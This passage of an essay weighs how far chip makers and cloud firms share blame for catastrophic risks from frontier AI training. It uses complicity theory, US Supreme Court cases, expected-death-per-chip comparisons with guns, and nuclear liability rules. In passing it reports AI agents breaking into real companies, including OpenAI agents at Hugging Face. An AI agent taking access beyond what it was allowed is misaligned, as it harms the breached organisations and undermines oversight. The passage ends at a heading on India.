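How careful a supplier must be depends on how likely it is that the customer is in the wrong, how serious the wrong would be, and what would be lost by refusing to sell. Endangering everyone alive is a much more serious wrong than stealing a bicycle. But refusing to supply a frontier developer may also do far more harm than refusing to buy a cheap bicycle that might be stolen, if it delays a cure. Uncertainty therefore doesn't oblige the supplier to refuse, but the lack of proof that the customer is in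 the wrong isn't enough to justify the sale.

### Why two layers do not earn two discounts

A defender of the supplier may find this too harsh, because so much has to happen before a chip hurts anyone. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a batch of chips ends up in frontier training, and a 5% chance that frontier training ends in catastrophe. The combined chance is 1.5%, so each layer of dual use may seem to reduce the supplier's blame.

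The first layer does reduce the supplier's responsibility when the supplier doesn't know where its chips will go. A chip maker that sells to a cloud firm with thousands of tenants may not have helped any frontier developer. But when Amazon fills a campus with chips for Anthropic, the 30% becomes 100%, and the first layer no longer reduces Amazon's responsibility.

In the second layer, by contrast, the 5% risk is a factor in whether the developer acts wrongly at all. If the risk is small enough, given the benefits, the training is permissible and the supplier bears no blame. If it is too large, the developer commits a wrong every time it takes the risk, and the supplier helps it do so. Someone who lends his car to a drunk driver can't admit that drunk driving is wrong despite the low odds of a crash, and then use the same odds to excuse himself.

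The benefits of the training may justify the risk. But if they don't justify it for the developer, the supplier can't use the same benefits to excuse its help.

Selling to a customer who might do wrong is different from selling to one who will do wrong by putting others at risk. Suppose a dealer sells rifles to ten farmers, one of whom will commit a murder. Nine of his sales help nobody do wrong. Another dealer sells rifles to ten people who will each fire one shot towards a busy street, with a one in ten chance of killing somebody. Each dealer's customers will kill one person on average, but all ten of the second dealer's sales help someone do wrong. If frontier training is wrong because of its risk, its suppliers are like the second dealer.

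The size of the risk still matters, because a developer that exposes everyone to a 10% chance of death does something worse than one that exposes them to a 1% chance, and its supplier shares in something worse. But a lower risk only makes the developer's wrong less serious. It doesn't also reduce the supplier's share of responsibility for that wrong. If the second layer makes the training permissible, it removes the supplier's complicity altogether instead of just reducing it. If it doesn't, the supplier is helping with a wrong, however likely a good outcome is.

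### Helping someone take a reckless risk

In US and English law, people generally become accomplices to a crime only if they intend to help with it, although some courts accept knowledge as enough. In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish (1997) asked why recklessness is not enough. Someone who recklessly kills a person can be guilty of manslaughter without intending any harm, so it seems odd that recklessness should never make someone liable when the harm comes through somebody else.

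Kadish describes an employee who is ill in bed and wants some papers from his employer's safe. For convenience, he sends a man he knows to be a career burglar and gives him the combination, aware that the man may use it again. The burglar later returns and takes the cash. The employee was reckless, but he never intended to steal, as burglary requires. Kadish thinks it would be wrong to convict him of burglary, because his fault was risking a burglary, not taking part in one.

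Kadish's solution is to limit reckless complicity to crimes that people can commit recklessly, so that the helper and the principal are at fault in the same way. The employee would then avoid liability, unless legislators created a separate offence for people like him. But a father who lends his car to a son he knows to be a wild and hopeless driver would be liable if the son drove recklessly and killed someone, because both knowingly endangered the people on the road. The legal scholar Glanville Williams objected that the father was reckless in lending the car, while the son was reckless in driving it. Kadish replies that the two kinds of recklessness are connected, because the father disregarded the very danger that his son's driving posed.

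The fault that critics see in a frontier developer is also recklessness, since hardly anybody believes that it wants a catastrophe. Its supplier is therefore more like the father than the employee. An arms dealer who carelessly sells a rifle to a murderer is more like the employee, because the murderer has an intention that the dealer lacks. Murder may be the worse crime, but on Kadish's principle the developer's good intentions bring its supplier's fault closer to the developer's own than the dealer's is to the murderer's. People often assume instead that these intentions make the supplier less of an accomplice than an arms dealer.

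Another of Kadish's examples suggests that some suppliers would be accomplices even under the ordinary rule. The coach of a pistol team chooses a practice ground she knows is dangerously close to a footpath, and a student who also knows the danger accidentally kills a passer-by. If the student is guilty of manslaughter, so is the coach, because she intentionally helped him do the dangerous activity. A cloud firm that builds a cluster for a frontier training run intends the training to happen, just as the coach intends the practice. If the training is reckless and the firm knows the danger, it does not matter that the firm hopes nobody will be hurt. Reckless complicity better describes a chip maker that sells to a cloud firm and knows only that the firm's customers may include a frontier developer.

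### The worry about ordinary trade

The usual objection to reckless complicity is that it would make ordinary business legally risky. Williams thought it absurd to make a car-hire firm a party to arson because it knew a customer might commit it, or to make a barman a party to drunk driving. Kadish agrees if they know only that the crime might happen. He finds liability much less absurd if the barman knows of a risk so large and so hard to justify that serving another drink departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. This standard comes from the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft code, and the law already applies it to people who cause harm directly.

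Kadish also considers two other limits, which are to apply the doctrine only to serious crimes and to require that the help make a substantial difference. Under the second limit, nobody would become an accomplice by showing an arsonist how to fasten his seat belt. It would protect a caterer who feeds the engineers in a data centre, but not the firm that provides a hundred thousand accelerators.

The objection does apply to some of the chip trade. If Nvidia had to investigate every hospital and games studio before selling it a graphics card, medicine and entertainment would bear much of the cost. But frontier developers are few and easy to recognise, so a supplier could question them closely without investigating its other customers.

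Kadish suspects that the deeper reason for the law's reluctance is individualism, the belief that what other people freely do is their responsibility. To show its influence, he imagines someone who drives over a mountain in winter with bald tyres and bad brakes, and kills a hitchhiker. The accident also depended on a rainstorm, a sudden freeze and the hitchhiker being there. That made it less likely, but nobody thinks it makes the driver less guilty. But if another person's free choice comes between an act and the harm, people feel that much of the guilt has moved to that person.

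He finds this hard to defend rationally, but he thinks the feeling is too deep for the law to ignore. He accepts that each extra person whose choice is needed lowers the probability of harm, and that with enough of them the risk may no longer count as substantial. That could matter for the misuse of AI, where a developer has to train the model and a terrorist has to get it and use it. It matters less for loss of control, which can happen without a terrorist. And a probability that would be trivial if the worst outcome were a dented car may be substantial if the worst outcome is extinction.

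Kadish does not recommend changing the law, partly because he thinks America already punishes too many people. That is a good reason not to imprison chip sellers, but it doesn't apply to moral blame, which involves no legal punishment. The individualist objection is also weaker for a firm that builds to order, because although the developer freely chooses to train, a supplier that knows the plan also freely chooses to provide the equipment.

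### How large the supplier's part is

Someone is complicit only if they make some difference to what the wrongdoer does. Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that accomplices contribute causally to a wrong just as principals do, but through the principal's action. Help that has no effect is only an attempt, so a supplier whose accelerators sat in crates because the data centre had no electricity would not be complicit in any training.

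Gardner also answers the arms dealer who says somebody else would have made the sale. Christensen mainly doubts that claim, but Gardner's answer works even if the claim is true. The dealer has to justify his own sales. Pointing to other dealers' sales would justify his own only if he had sold in order to prevent them, and he plainly sold for the money.

This gives chip suppliers a defence only if they acted to prevent harm. A cloud firm that rented scarce capacity to a careful developer to keep a reckless one from getting it could, on Gardner's argument, cite the danger it prevented. A firm that rented to the highest bidder could not, even if that bidder happened to be careful. People at risk might reply that they care about their safety, not the supplier's motives. They would be right that the motive doesn't change the outcome, but a lucky outcome doesn't show that the supplier had a good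 reason for what it did.

Kaiserman (2021) argues in *Against Accomplice Liability* that criminal law should abolish the category of accomplice. In his example, a gun trader knows that a customer wants to kill someone, doesn't care either way, and sells him the gun. In English law the trader is guilty of murder. So, in principle, is someone who knowingly helps the killer by looking after his dog. Kaiserman thinks a just law would not convict either of them of a murder they did not commit. It would hold each responsible for contributing to a death, in proportion to the size of the contribution.

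To measure a contribution, he asks how likely the harm was given that cause, and compares this with the same probability for the other causes:

contribution of cause *i* = P(harm given *i*) ÷ the sum of P(harm given each cause)

Suppose the killer had two helpers, one who sold him a gun and one who found the victim. Guns are easy to buy, so he had a 90% chance of getting one without the seller. The victim was well hidden, so he had only a 10% chance of finding him without help. With only the seller's help, the chance of the killing was therefore 10%, because the killer still had to find the victim. With only the other helper's, it was 90%, because he still had to get a gun. Leaving aside the killer's own actions, the seller's contribution is 10 ÷ (10 + 90), or a tenth, and the other helper's is nine tenths. If guns were rare and the victim lived at a known address, the shares would be reversed.

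One could apply the same measure to a frontier training run. Accelerators are scarce and hard to replace, so their supplier probably contributes much more than the firm that constructs the building. A supplier that says nobody could train such models without its chips is also, perhaps unintentionally, claiming a larger share of the responsibility. That share would shrink if chips became as easy to buy as building materials.

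Kaiserman stresses that two people can both be fully responsible for the same harm, so a supplier can't reduce its own responsibility by pointing to the developer's. Still, the developer is usually more responsible, because it chooses how to train and test the model and when to release it, while the supplier mostly chooses whether to provide the machines and on what terms.

Kaiserman and Gardner write mainly about wrongs already committed. Busby (2008), in *Analyzing Complicity in Risk*, deals with the risk itself. He suggests looking at how much people contribute to a risk, what they know about it, how much freedom they have and whether they choose to be involved. People who intend to add to a risk are the most complicit, those who knowingly add to it as a by-product of something else are less so, and those who don't act intentionally at all are the least. He discusses the man who sold guns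 to the killers at Columbine High School in Colorado. The seller had at worst been reckless about their plans, and prosecutors did not charge him with complicity in the murders. But Busby finds it very hard to believe that the seller had no moral complicity, since anyone can imagine what a gun might do.

Busby is mostly interested in people who bear a risk and may also help create it by taking the benefits. By his standards, someone who pays for a chatbot is slightly complicit in frontier training, because subscriptions help pay for the next model. Hansson's Ms Smith, the farmer in Malawi who has never used one, isn't complicit at all. A firm that rents a developer a whole cluster is far more involved than the subscriber, because it provides much more, knows more about the project and can refuse. A young cloud firm with large debts and one big tenant is less free to refuse than Nvidia, though.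 Busby offers this as a way for people to examine their assumptions about responsibility, but it cannot produce a score.

### When the customer announces the danger

Unlike most arms buyers, frontier developers come close to warning their suppliers that they might kill everyone by accident. Amodei has put the chance of catastrophe at 10–25%, and OpenAI described its agents' break-in at Hugging Face as a warning shot.

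Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and such statements make it hard for a supplier to claim it was unaware. If a man asks to borrow a car and says there is a one in six chance he will run somebody over, the owner can't later claim he had no idea, though he might have good reason to think the man was wrong, perhaps because he knew the man was a nervous but excellent driver. Similarly, a supplier that has studied the question and agrees with LeCun that the risk is below 0.01% does not consciously disregard a large risk, even if it is mistaken. A supplier that has never studied the question and prefers LeCun's number because it is good for business is in a much weaker position.

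The developer also gives a different warning from the gun trader's customer, who says he wants to kill someone. The developer says that it wants to build something useful, that this might go terribly wrong, and that it is trying to prevent that. Such honesty can be a sign of care. It is better to lend a car to someone who notices that the brakes feel soft and promises to have them checked than to someone who doesn't notice.

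If a developer's warning itself made the supplier complicit, developers would learn to keep quiet, and suppliers would prefer customers who did. Responsibility should therefore depend on what the supplier knows or could easily find out, whether or not the customer mentions it. A supplier to a silent developer can read other developers' warnings, since they all train similar models. A warning from its own customer gives the supplier an obvious occasion to ask what the customer is doing about the danger, and a supplier that doesn't ask has little excuse.

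### Three cases in the US Supreme Court

Someone might sue a supplier for aiding and abetting, the legal term for helping or encouraging somebody else's wrong. In three recent cases, the US Supreme Court has made such suits harder to win.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack on a nightclub in Istanbul. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2023), the plaintiffs argued that Facebook, Google and Twitter had aided the group by letting it recruit, raise money and spread its views on their platforms. They relied on a 2016 law that allows suits against anyone who aids an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that they had no valid claim. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the justices required conscious and culpable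 participation, and that doing little to keep terrorists off a platform did not meet that standard. The law firm Akerman adds that the Court found the link between the companies and the attack too remote. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson described the decision as narrow in important respects.

*The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, notes that the platforms were open to all comers, so the companies knew only in general terms that terrorists might be among their users. That description fits a shop that sells graphics cards fairly well, but not a cloud firm that signs a contract with one developer and plans a data centre around its needs. Even so, the Istanbul attack in the Twitter case was plainly illegal and frontier training is not, so anyone suing the cloud firm would have trouble identifying a legal wrong that it had aided.

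In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government sued seven American gun makers, alleging that they designed, marketed and sold guns in ways they knew would arm drug cartels. A federal law shields gun makers from most lawsuits, with an exception for firms that knowingly break a law on the sale or marketing of guns and thereby cause the harm (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, 2025). To use the exception, Mexico tried to show that the makers had aided dealers who sold guns illegally to traffickers.

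The Court unanimously rejected the suit because Mexico had not plausibly alleged such aid. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer does not become the accomplice of independent shops merely by failing to make them obey the law (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* gives a broader summary, in which a business does not aid a crime through routine activity that happens to assist it, even if the business knows that criminals will misuse some of its products. The Chamber is a business lobby that had filed a brief in the case, so one would expect it to read the ruling generously. Justice Jackson added that Mexico was blaming the industry for practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit" (quoted in Howe, *Justices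 reject Mexico's suit*). A court could say the same about supplying frontier training.

The facts alleged in *Cisco v. Doe* (2026) are much closer to the case of a technology supplier that knows what a particular customer is doing. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government has persecuted since 1999, said that Cisco had designed and built a surveillance system that the authorities used to find, arrest and torture them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent recounts their allegations that Chinese engineers could not have built the system at the time, that Cisco promised in its marketing to serve the crackdown, and that its engineers in California kept improving the system. No court has decided whether these allegations are true.

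The plaintiffs lost in June 2026, for reasons that had little to do with what Cisco had done. They relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in American courts over violations of international law. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), six justices held that only Congress may create new rights to sue for such violations. Nobody can sue over help with a violation unless they can sue over the violation itself. One plaintiff also sued under a 1991 law against torture, but eight justices agreed that it doesn't cover aiding and abetting, which the majority stressed Congress had not mentioned. The Court acknowledged that such cases often involve "heinous and inhumane acts".

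Cisco escaped the lawsuit even though, if the allegations are true, it did something much worse than rent computers to a chatbot company. Escaping a lawsuit is therefore poor evidence that a supplier has done nothing wrong. The Court's reasons concern who should make law, how far liability should reach and what legislators wrote. These are good questions for a court, but a poor starting point for judging whether Cisco behaved decently.

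Even if no court would hold Nvidia responsible for what its customers do, that would not distinguish it from an arms seller, because the law seems to treat the two industries alike. Gun makers won when Mexico sued them. Congress has also given them special protection, as nuclear liability rules do for reactor suppliers, although Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* points out that this protection has limits. Anyone who wants to distinguish the two industries needs a reason other than legal liability.

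### The supplier's own risky act

So far the supplier's responsibility has depended on a developer who does something wrong. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, calls this kind of liability derivative and argues that many cases can be explained without it. Suppose I want an innocent enemy dead and ask a friend to kill him, thinking there is a 60% chance that he will, and he does. Now suppose I instead build a machine that works 60% of the time, and it kills my enemy. Bazargan-Forward holds that I am liable on the same basis in both cases, because I culpably did something that caused a death, and that the friend's free choice makes no difference to this.

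On this view, even if the developer has done nothing wrong, a supplier must answer directly for the risk it creates by supplying, as it would for a machine that might explode. Kaiserman shows why this matters with the example of a woman who hands a man a gun loaded with live ammunition and tells him it holds blanks. He fires it to frighten someone and kills that person. He isn't a murderer, so the woman can't be an accomplice to murder, but she is more to blame than he is.

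Suppose a cloud firm discovers that hackers have got into its network but says nothing, for fear of losing its best customer. That customer, an AI developer that has taken every reasonable precaution, trains a dangerous model on the network, and the hackers steal it. The developer may have acted permissibly given what it knew, but the cloud firm endangered the public, and would have done so even if the hackers had failed to steal the model.

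A supplier can also create too much risk through sales that each look acceptable. Imagine that the most risk the world should accept from frontier training is 2%, and that five developers each add an independent risk of 0.5%. Each may reasonably think that it is well within the limit. But the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

1 − 0.995⁵ ≈ 2.5%

which is above it. A chip maker that equips all five is in a better position to notice this than any of them. It can't excuse itself by showing that each customer, taken alone, was behaving acceptably, because its own conduct consists of all five sales.

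A judgement of direct responsibility can take account of how much each supplier adds to the danger. A cooling pump that any of fifty firms could have supplied adds almost nothing, while a large batch of scarce accelerators may add enough to worry about. We can therefore hold suppliers directly responsible without treating every electricity company, builder and pump maker that contributes to frontier training as if it had built a machine that might kill everyone.

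Bazargan-Forward thinks derivative liability is still needed for cases in which no single contribution makes a difference. He imagines a villain who openly collects money to hire an assassin and receives far more than he needs. No one donation was necessary, but the donors seem liable for the murder, which Bazargan-Forward explains by saying that the assassination is carried out on their behalf. This explanation fits chip suppliers poorly, because Anthropic doesn't train models on Nvidia's behalf. A supplier that also invested in a developer and pressed it to build more powerful models would be closer to the donors. When Google trains its own models on its own chips, it is the developer.

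The supplier's own act has to pass the same tests of permissible risk as the developer's. Here the two probabilities from the discount argument should be multiplied, because the chance that the chips go to frontier training and the chance that the training ends in disaster both affect how dangerous the sale is. But the supplier also has to count the size of the disaster. If one batch of chips had a 1.5% chance of killing 8 billion people, the sale would cause 120 million deaths on average. The seriousness of the supplier's act depends on how much risk its batch adds, which must be far less than this, since frontier training uses a great many batches and most of the risk would remain without any one of them.

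## Comparing expected harm per unit sold

Frontier training uses millions of chips, so any one of them accounts for only a small part of the risk. To compare a chip with a gun, we can estimate how many deaths to expect, on average, from each. For a chip, the estimate is

deaths per chip = *s* × *p* × *D* ÷ *n*

where *s* is the chance that the chip goes to frontier training, *p* is the chance that this training causes a catastrophe, *D* is the number of people the catastrophe would kill, and *n* is the number of chips in frontier training.

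### A first calculation with round numbers

Suppose a cloud firm buys a chip for a frontier developer's cluster, so that *s* is 1. Suppose also that frontier training has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that 10 million chips take part in it. The expected number of deaths is 80 million, or 8 per chip. If the seller knows only that one chip in ten goes to frontier training, *s* is 0.1 and the expected number of deaths per chip is 0.8.

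The figure of 8 is one chip's share of the expected deaths from a disaster that probably won't happen, so the chip will most likely kill nobody.

For guns, suppose that a billion of them cause 250,000 deaths a year and that each stays in use for 20 years. Then

250,000 ÷ 1 billion × 20 = 0.005

or one death for every 200 guns. On these numbers, the frontier developer's chip has 1,600 times the expected deaths of a gun, and the chip with an uncertain destination has 160 times.

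A chip and a gun would have the same expected harm if *p* were about 6 in a million with *s* at 1, or about 6 in 100,000 with *s* at 0.1.

### Counting guns and gun deaths

The round numbers for guns are close to the published ones. The Small Arms Survey's *Global Firearms Holdings* estimates that there were just over a billion firearms in the world in 2017, of which civilians owned 857 million, armies 133 million and police forces 23 million. *Broken Ambitions* (Boo and Hideg, 2024) puts violent deaths in 2021 at about 580,000, about 45% of them from firearms. That is roughly 261,000 firearm deaths in a year, which gives 0.005 deaths per gun over 20 years, as before.

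The death toll is uncertain, partly because Boo and Hideg had to estimate the nearly 29% of entries missing from their database for 2015–2021. They also leave out suicides. *An Evaluation of Firearm Injuries in the Emergency Department* cites a figure of 251,000 gun deaths in 2016, and *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* gives a similar total that includes suicides. Adding the 251,000 to Boo and Hideg's total would count most murders twice, but it gives a safe upper limit of about 510,000 deaths a year, or 0.01 per gun.

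The 20-year working life is a guess, and a well-kept rifle can last much longer. With a working life of 50 years and the upper limit for deaths, the figure rises to about 0.025 deaths per gun. Military guns may also be more dangerous than average. Boo and Hideg count 131,000 direct deaths in armed conflict in 2021. Attributing all of them to guns from military arsenals gives about 0.02 deaths per military gun over 20 years, which is a large overestimate because bombs and shells also kill people.

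People who condemn arms dealers usually have in mind sales that do far more harm than the average. If a smuggler delivers a thousand rifles to a militia that then kills 500 villagers, that is half a death per rifle, 100 times the world average of 0.005. The world average is lower because it covers the whole gun trade, and most guns never kill anyone.

### Counting the chips that share the risk

A simple count of chips would mislead because they differ so much in computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore uses H100-equivalents, each equal to the rated computing power of one Nvidia H100. One of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and one of Amazon's Trainium2 chips as about two thirds of one. Below, "chip" means one H100-equivalent, so the results for a GB200 are about 2.5 times those given per chip.

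According to Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI used a total of about 6.1 million chips at the end of 2025. If all five used about half of their chips for research and development, as OpenAI did, about 3 million chips were doing frontier training. With *n* at 3 million, a 1% risk of extinction comes to 27 expected deaths per chip.

Including the chips that run finished models would be reasonable, because a model has to run somewhere to do any damage. That would double *n* and halve the result to about 13. The boundary of frontier work is also unclear. Epoch AI says in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that it has no firm definition separating frontier AI from uses such as generating video.

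When the seller doesn't know where a chip will go, *s* is simply the share of all chips that frontier training uses. If *N* is the number of chips in the world, *s* equals *n* ÷ *N*, and the formula becomes

(*n* ÷ *N*) × *p* × *D* ÷ *n* = *p* × *D* ÷ *N*

The expected harm from a chip with an unknown destination doesn't depend on how many chips are used in frontier training. If frontier training takes a larger share of the world's chips, any given chip is more likely to end up there, but it then accounts for a smaller part of the risk. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million chips were running at the end of 2025, assuming that buyers take three months to install them. A 1% risk of extinction then comes to 5 expected deaths per chip. This is about a fifth of the 27 expected deaths for a chip used in frontier training, because chips have many other uses.

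These counts will soon be out of date. Epoch AI finds that the amount of new computing added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, total sales would pass a billion chips in about 2030. Most estimates of *p* cover decades, so it is misleading to attribute all of that risk to the 3 million chips that were training frontier models in 2025, when chips sold later will share it. With a billion chips in frontier training, a 1% risk of extinction comes to 0.08 deaths per chip, still 16 times the figure for a gun.

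### How the answer changes with the risk

The newest expert estimates of *p* come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June of that year. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause this by 2100 if progress is "slow", meaning that AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. The estimate was 10% if progress is "rapid", meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Since such a catastrophe might spare most of humanity, the table uses a lower *D* of 800 million, the smallest number of deaths that would qualify.

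The table applies the formula to these estimates and some earlier ones. The first column of results is for a seller who knows the chip will go to frontier training, and the second is for one who doesn't know where it will go. The last column shows the results if a billion chips share the risk. The comparable figure for a gun is 0.005.

| Whose estimate | *p* | *D* | Deaths per chip, 3 million in frontier training | Deaths per chip, destination unknown | Deaths per chip, a billion in frontier training |
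|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | under 0.01% | 8 billion | under 0.27 | under 0.05 | under 0.0008 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | 2% | 800 million | 5.3 | 1 | 0.016 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | 10% | 800 million | 27 | 5 | 0.08 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | 8 billion | 133 | 25 | 0.4 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (mean) | 16.2% | 8 billion | 432 | 81 | 1.3 |
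| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | 8 billion | about 2,700 | 500 | 8 |

The researchers' figures are somewhat too high because their question covered more than extinction. Even so, nearly every result in the table is higher than the figure for a gun, usually much higher. Someone who agrees with LeCun can calculate a lower expected harm for a chip than for a gun, most easily by dividing the risk among a billion chips. LeCun gave only an upper limit, and a chance below about 2 in a million would bring the first column down to the level of a gun too.

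The table may still overstate the expected harm from today's chips, which will wear out or become obsolete long before 2100. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. With 3 million chips, that is 0.2 and 2.7 expected deaths per chip. If a billion chips shared the risk by then, the figures would be 0.0006 and 0.008. The second is slightly above the figure for a gun, but the first is below it, so LeCun's view isn't the only one that can put a chip below a gun.

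Errors in counting chips hardly matter compared with errors in estimating *p*. Most of Epoch AI's ranges for chip sales span a factor of about two, while the estimates of *p* in the table span a factor of about 10,000.

Smaller disasters also add little to the expected deaths per chip. The experts in the same survey gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause at least one event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. At that probability, an event that killed exactly 50 people would add about 0.00001 expected deaths per chip, even with only 3 million chips. To match guns, 3 million chips would have to cause about 15,000 deaths. The case that chips are more dangerous than guns therefore depends on very large disasters, which nobody has seen AI cause, whereas people die from gunshots every day.

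The comparison also depends on the unit. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $25,000. If a gun costs $500, the same money buys 50 guns, which together account for 0.25 expected deaths. A dollar spent on frontier chips then causes as many expected deaths as a dollar spent on guns when *p* is about 1 in 10,000, which is LeCun's upper limit. Comparing harm per dollar may be more useful to a supplier deciding how to earn its next billion dollars, and it is 50 times more favourable to chips than comparing harm per unit.

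### One more chip and one more gun

All these figures are averages, but a seller deciding about one sale needs to know how many deaths that sale would add, which can be very different from the average. If a developer already has enough computing power to build a dangerous model, another thousand chips may change almost nothing.

If the risk of extinction is 1% with 3 million chips, and 10% more chips would raise it to 1.01%, the extra 300,000 chips would add 0.01 percentage points of risk. That is 800,000 expected deaths, or 2.7 per extra chip, a tenth of the average of 27 per chip. An extra chip would be no worse than an average gun only if 10% more chips raised the risk to no more than about 1.00002%.

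Nobody knows how much selling one more chip changes the risk of a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey suggests that the effect is not zero. Experts thought a catastrophe about five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, and forecasters explained that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. More chips presumably make progress faster, but so do better algorithms, and the survey doesn't separate the two. An extra chip could lower the risk if a developer used it for safety research. If another supplier would have filled the order anyway, the sale may add very little risk.

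The average is also a poor guide to the effect of one more gun. According to *Firearm injury*, Americans own about 40% of the world's guns, or roughly 400 million. *An Evaluation of Firearm Injuries in the Emergency Department* gives 39,707 gun deaths in the United States in 2019. At that rate, there would be about 0.002 deaths per gun over 20 years, less than half the world average. This may be partly because many American owners have several guns, and a sixth rifle probably adds less danger than the first.

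The first gun sold to a household may have a higher expected harm than the average gun sold. *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021* (Weaver, Bertolacci and colleagues, 2025) reports that easy access to lethal means such as firearms is associated with higher suicide rates, and that restricting access can prevent suicides. If so, some people who shoot themselves would have lived had their household never bought a gun.

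### Benefits, doubt and blame

Neither figure includes the lives that the product saves. At a 1% risk of extinction, each of 3 million chips would have to save 27 lives to make up for the expected deaths. Anyone who divides the harm by the number of chips has to divide the benefits in the same way. If frontier training led to cures that saved 300 million people, each chip's share would be 100 lives.

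Guns need to save only one life for every 200 sold to offset the deaths they cause. They may well do this where they deter an invasion, and some of the people they kill are attackers shot in self-defence. The benefits of either product could outweigh the harm, so a high number of expected deaths does not by itself show that a sale is wrong.

Using only the most likely estimate of *p* can greatly understate the risk. Suppose a supplier is 90% confident that the risk is 0.01% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 10%. The weighted average is about 1%, and almost all of it comes from the higher estimate, which the supplier thinks is probably wrong. Even if the supplier was sure that the risk was either 5% or zero, it could give the 5% estimate no more than about a 1 in 27,000 chance of being right if the result was to be as low as a gun's in the first column of results. Hardly anyone can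 honestly be that confident about such a disputed question.

Still, it seems fair to require some evidence for a probability before including it in the sum, because otherwise any imagined disaster could rule out a sale. Frontier AI meets that standard better than most imagined disasters do, since AI agents have already broken into real companies, but the evidence is too weak to establish whether *p* is 0.1% or 10%. The figure for chips rests mostly on opinion, and writing it as a decimal makes it look more like the figure for guns, which comes from counting deaths, than it is.

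Expected harm per unit also doesn't measure blame, because the formula leaves out intent. When Kaiserman's gun trader knowingly arms a killer, the expected number of deaths may be close to 1. At a 1% risk, the figure for a chip used in frontier training is 27, yet few people would call the chip salesman worse than the trader.

The formula does show how much a long chain of events can reduce the danger of a sale. With 8 billion lives at stake and 3 million chips, that is about 2,700 lives per chip, more than 500,000 times the figure for a gun. If each layer of dual use cut the chance of harm by a factor of ten, two layers would cut it by a factor of 100, but making a chip as safe as a gun would take nearly six. A chip's distance from the harm is therefore a weak defence unless the risk is tiny or an enormous number of chips share it. The benefits of frontier training are a better defence for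 the supplier, because large enough benefits could outweigh the expected deaths even if the chip were only one step from the harm.

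## Suppliers to other beneficial activities that carry catastrophic risk

A nuclear reactor maker's customers want to generate electricity, but an accident at one of their plants may kill people who never used its power. Suppliers to frontier AI developers are in a similar position, because the same activity produces both the benefit and the danger. Yet hardly anyone calls a reactor maker an arms dealer unless it sells to a government that may want a nuclear bomb.

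Companies that make DNA to order and companies that make hazardous chemicals also have customers like this. Four questions help to show how closely each kind of supplier resembles a supplier of frontier training:

1. Is the customer's activity beneficial?
2. Is the harm a side effect of the activity?
3. Can the supplier make the activity safer?
4. Who pays if it fails?

### Reactor makers and the cost of an accident

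When the US government first offered licences for commercial nuclear plants, electricity companies mostly stayed away because they could not get affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Reactor makers had the same worry. Even a firm that thinks an accident very unlikely may not want to risk being ruined by one. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that, from the industry's beginnings, limits on the liability of both utilities and reactor suppliers were generally considered necessary for commercial nuclear power. Congress provided them in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

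Under the Price-Anderson Act, a nuclear plant's operator has to buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the owners of all large US reactors share the excess equally, up to a cap for each reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) calls these payments "retrospective premiums", because the owners pay them only after an accident. This gives each owner a reason to care how carefully the others run their plants.

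The insurance and the shared fund also cover suppliers. A victim can sue the maker of a faulty valve, but the money comes from the operator's insurance and then from the fund. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences calls this economic channelling. Under legal channelling, victims can sue only the operator, even if somebody else was at fault. The main international agreements (the Paris and Vienna conventions and a 1997 convention on supplementary compensation) use legal channelling.

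The American system worked fairly well after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers had $140 million available, and NRC's *Nuclear Insurance* describes how their staff advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. Nobody had to prove which company's mistake had caused the accident before families received this money. The staff asked families to return what they did not spend, and some did. The insurers also made up the lost wages of more than 600 individuals and families.

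The Act protected suppliers partly because many were small firms that sold parts and could never have paid for a serious accident. Critics have complained since the 1970s that it protects giants like Westinghouse and General Electric just as well. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), whose members included Westinghouse and GE Hitachi, told the US Department of Energy that each member had a "vital interest" in keeping the cover it gets under the Act as a government contractor. The Department of Energy (2023) later defended this cover as good for both suppliers and the public.

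Channelling determines who pays for the damage without deciding who is to blame. Legal channelling gives a supplier that knowingly ships a cracked reactor vessel the same protection from victims' lawsuits as one that checks every weld.

### India's attempt to make suppliers pay

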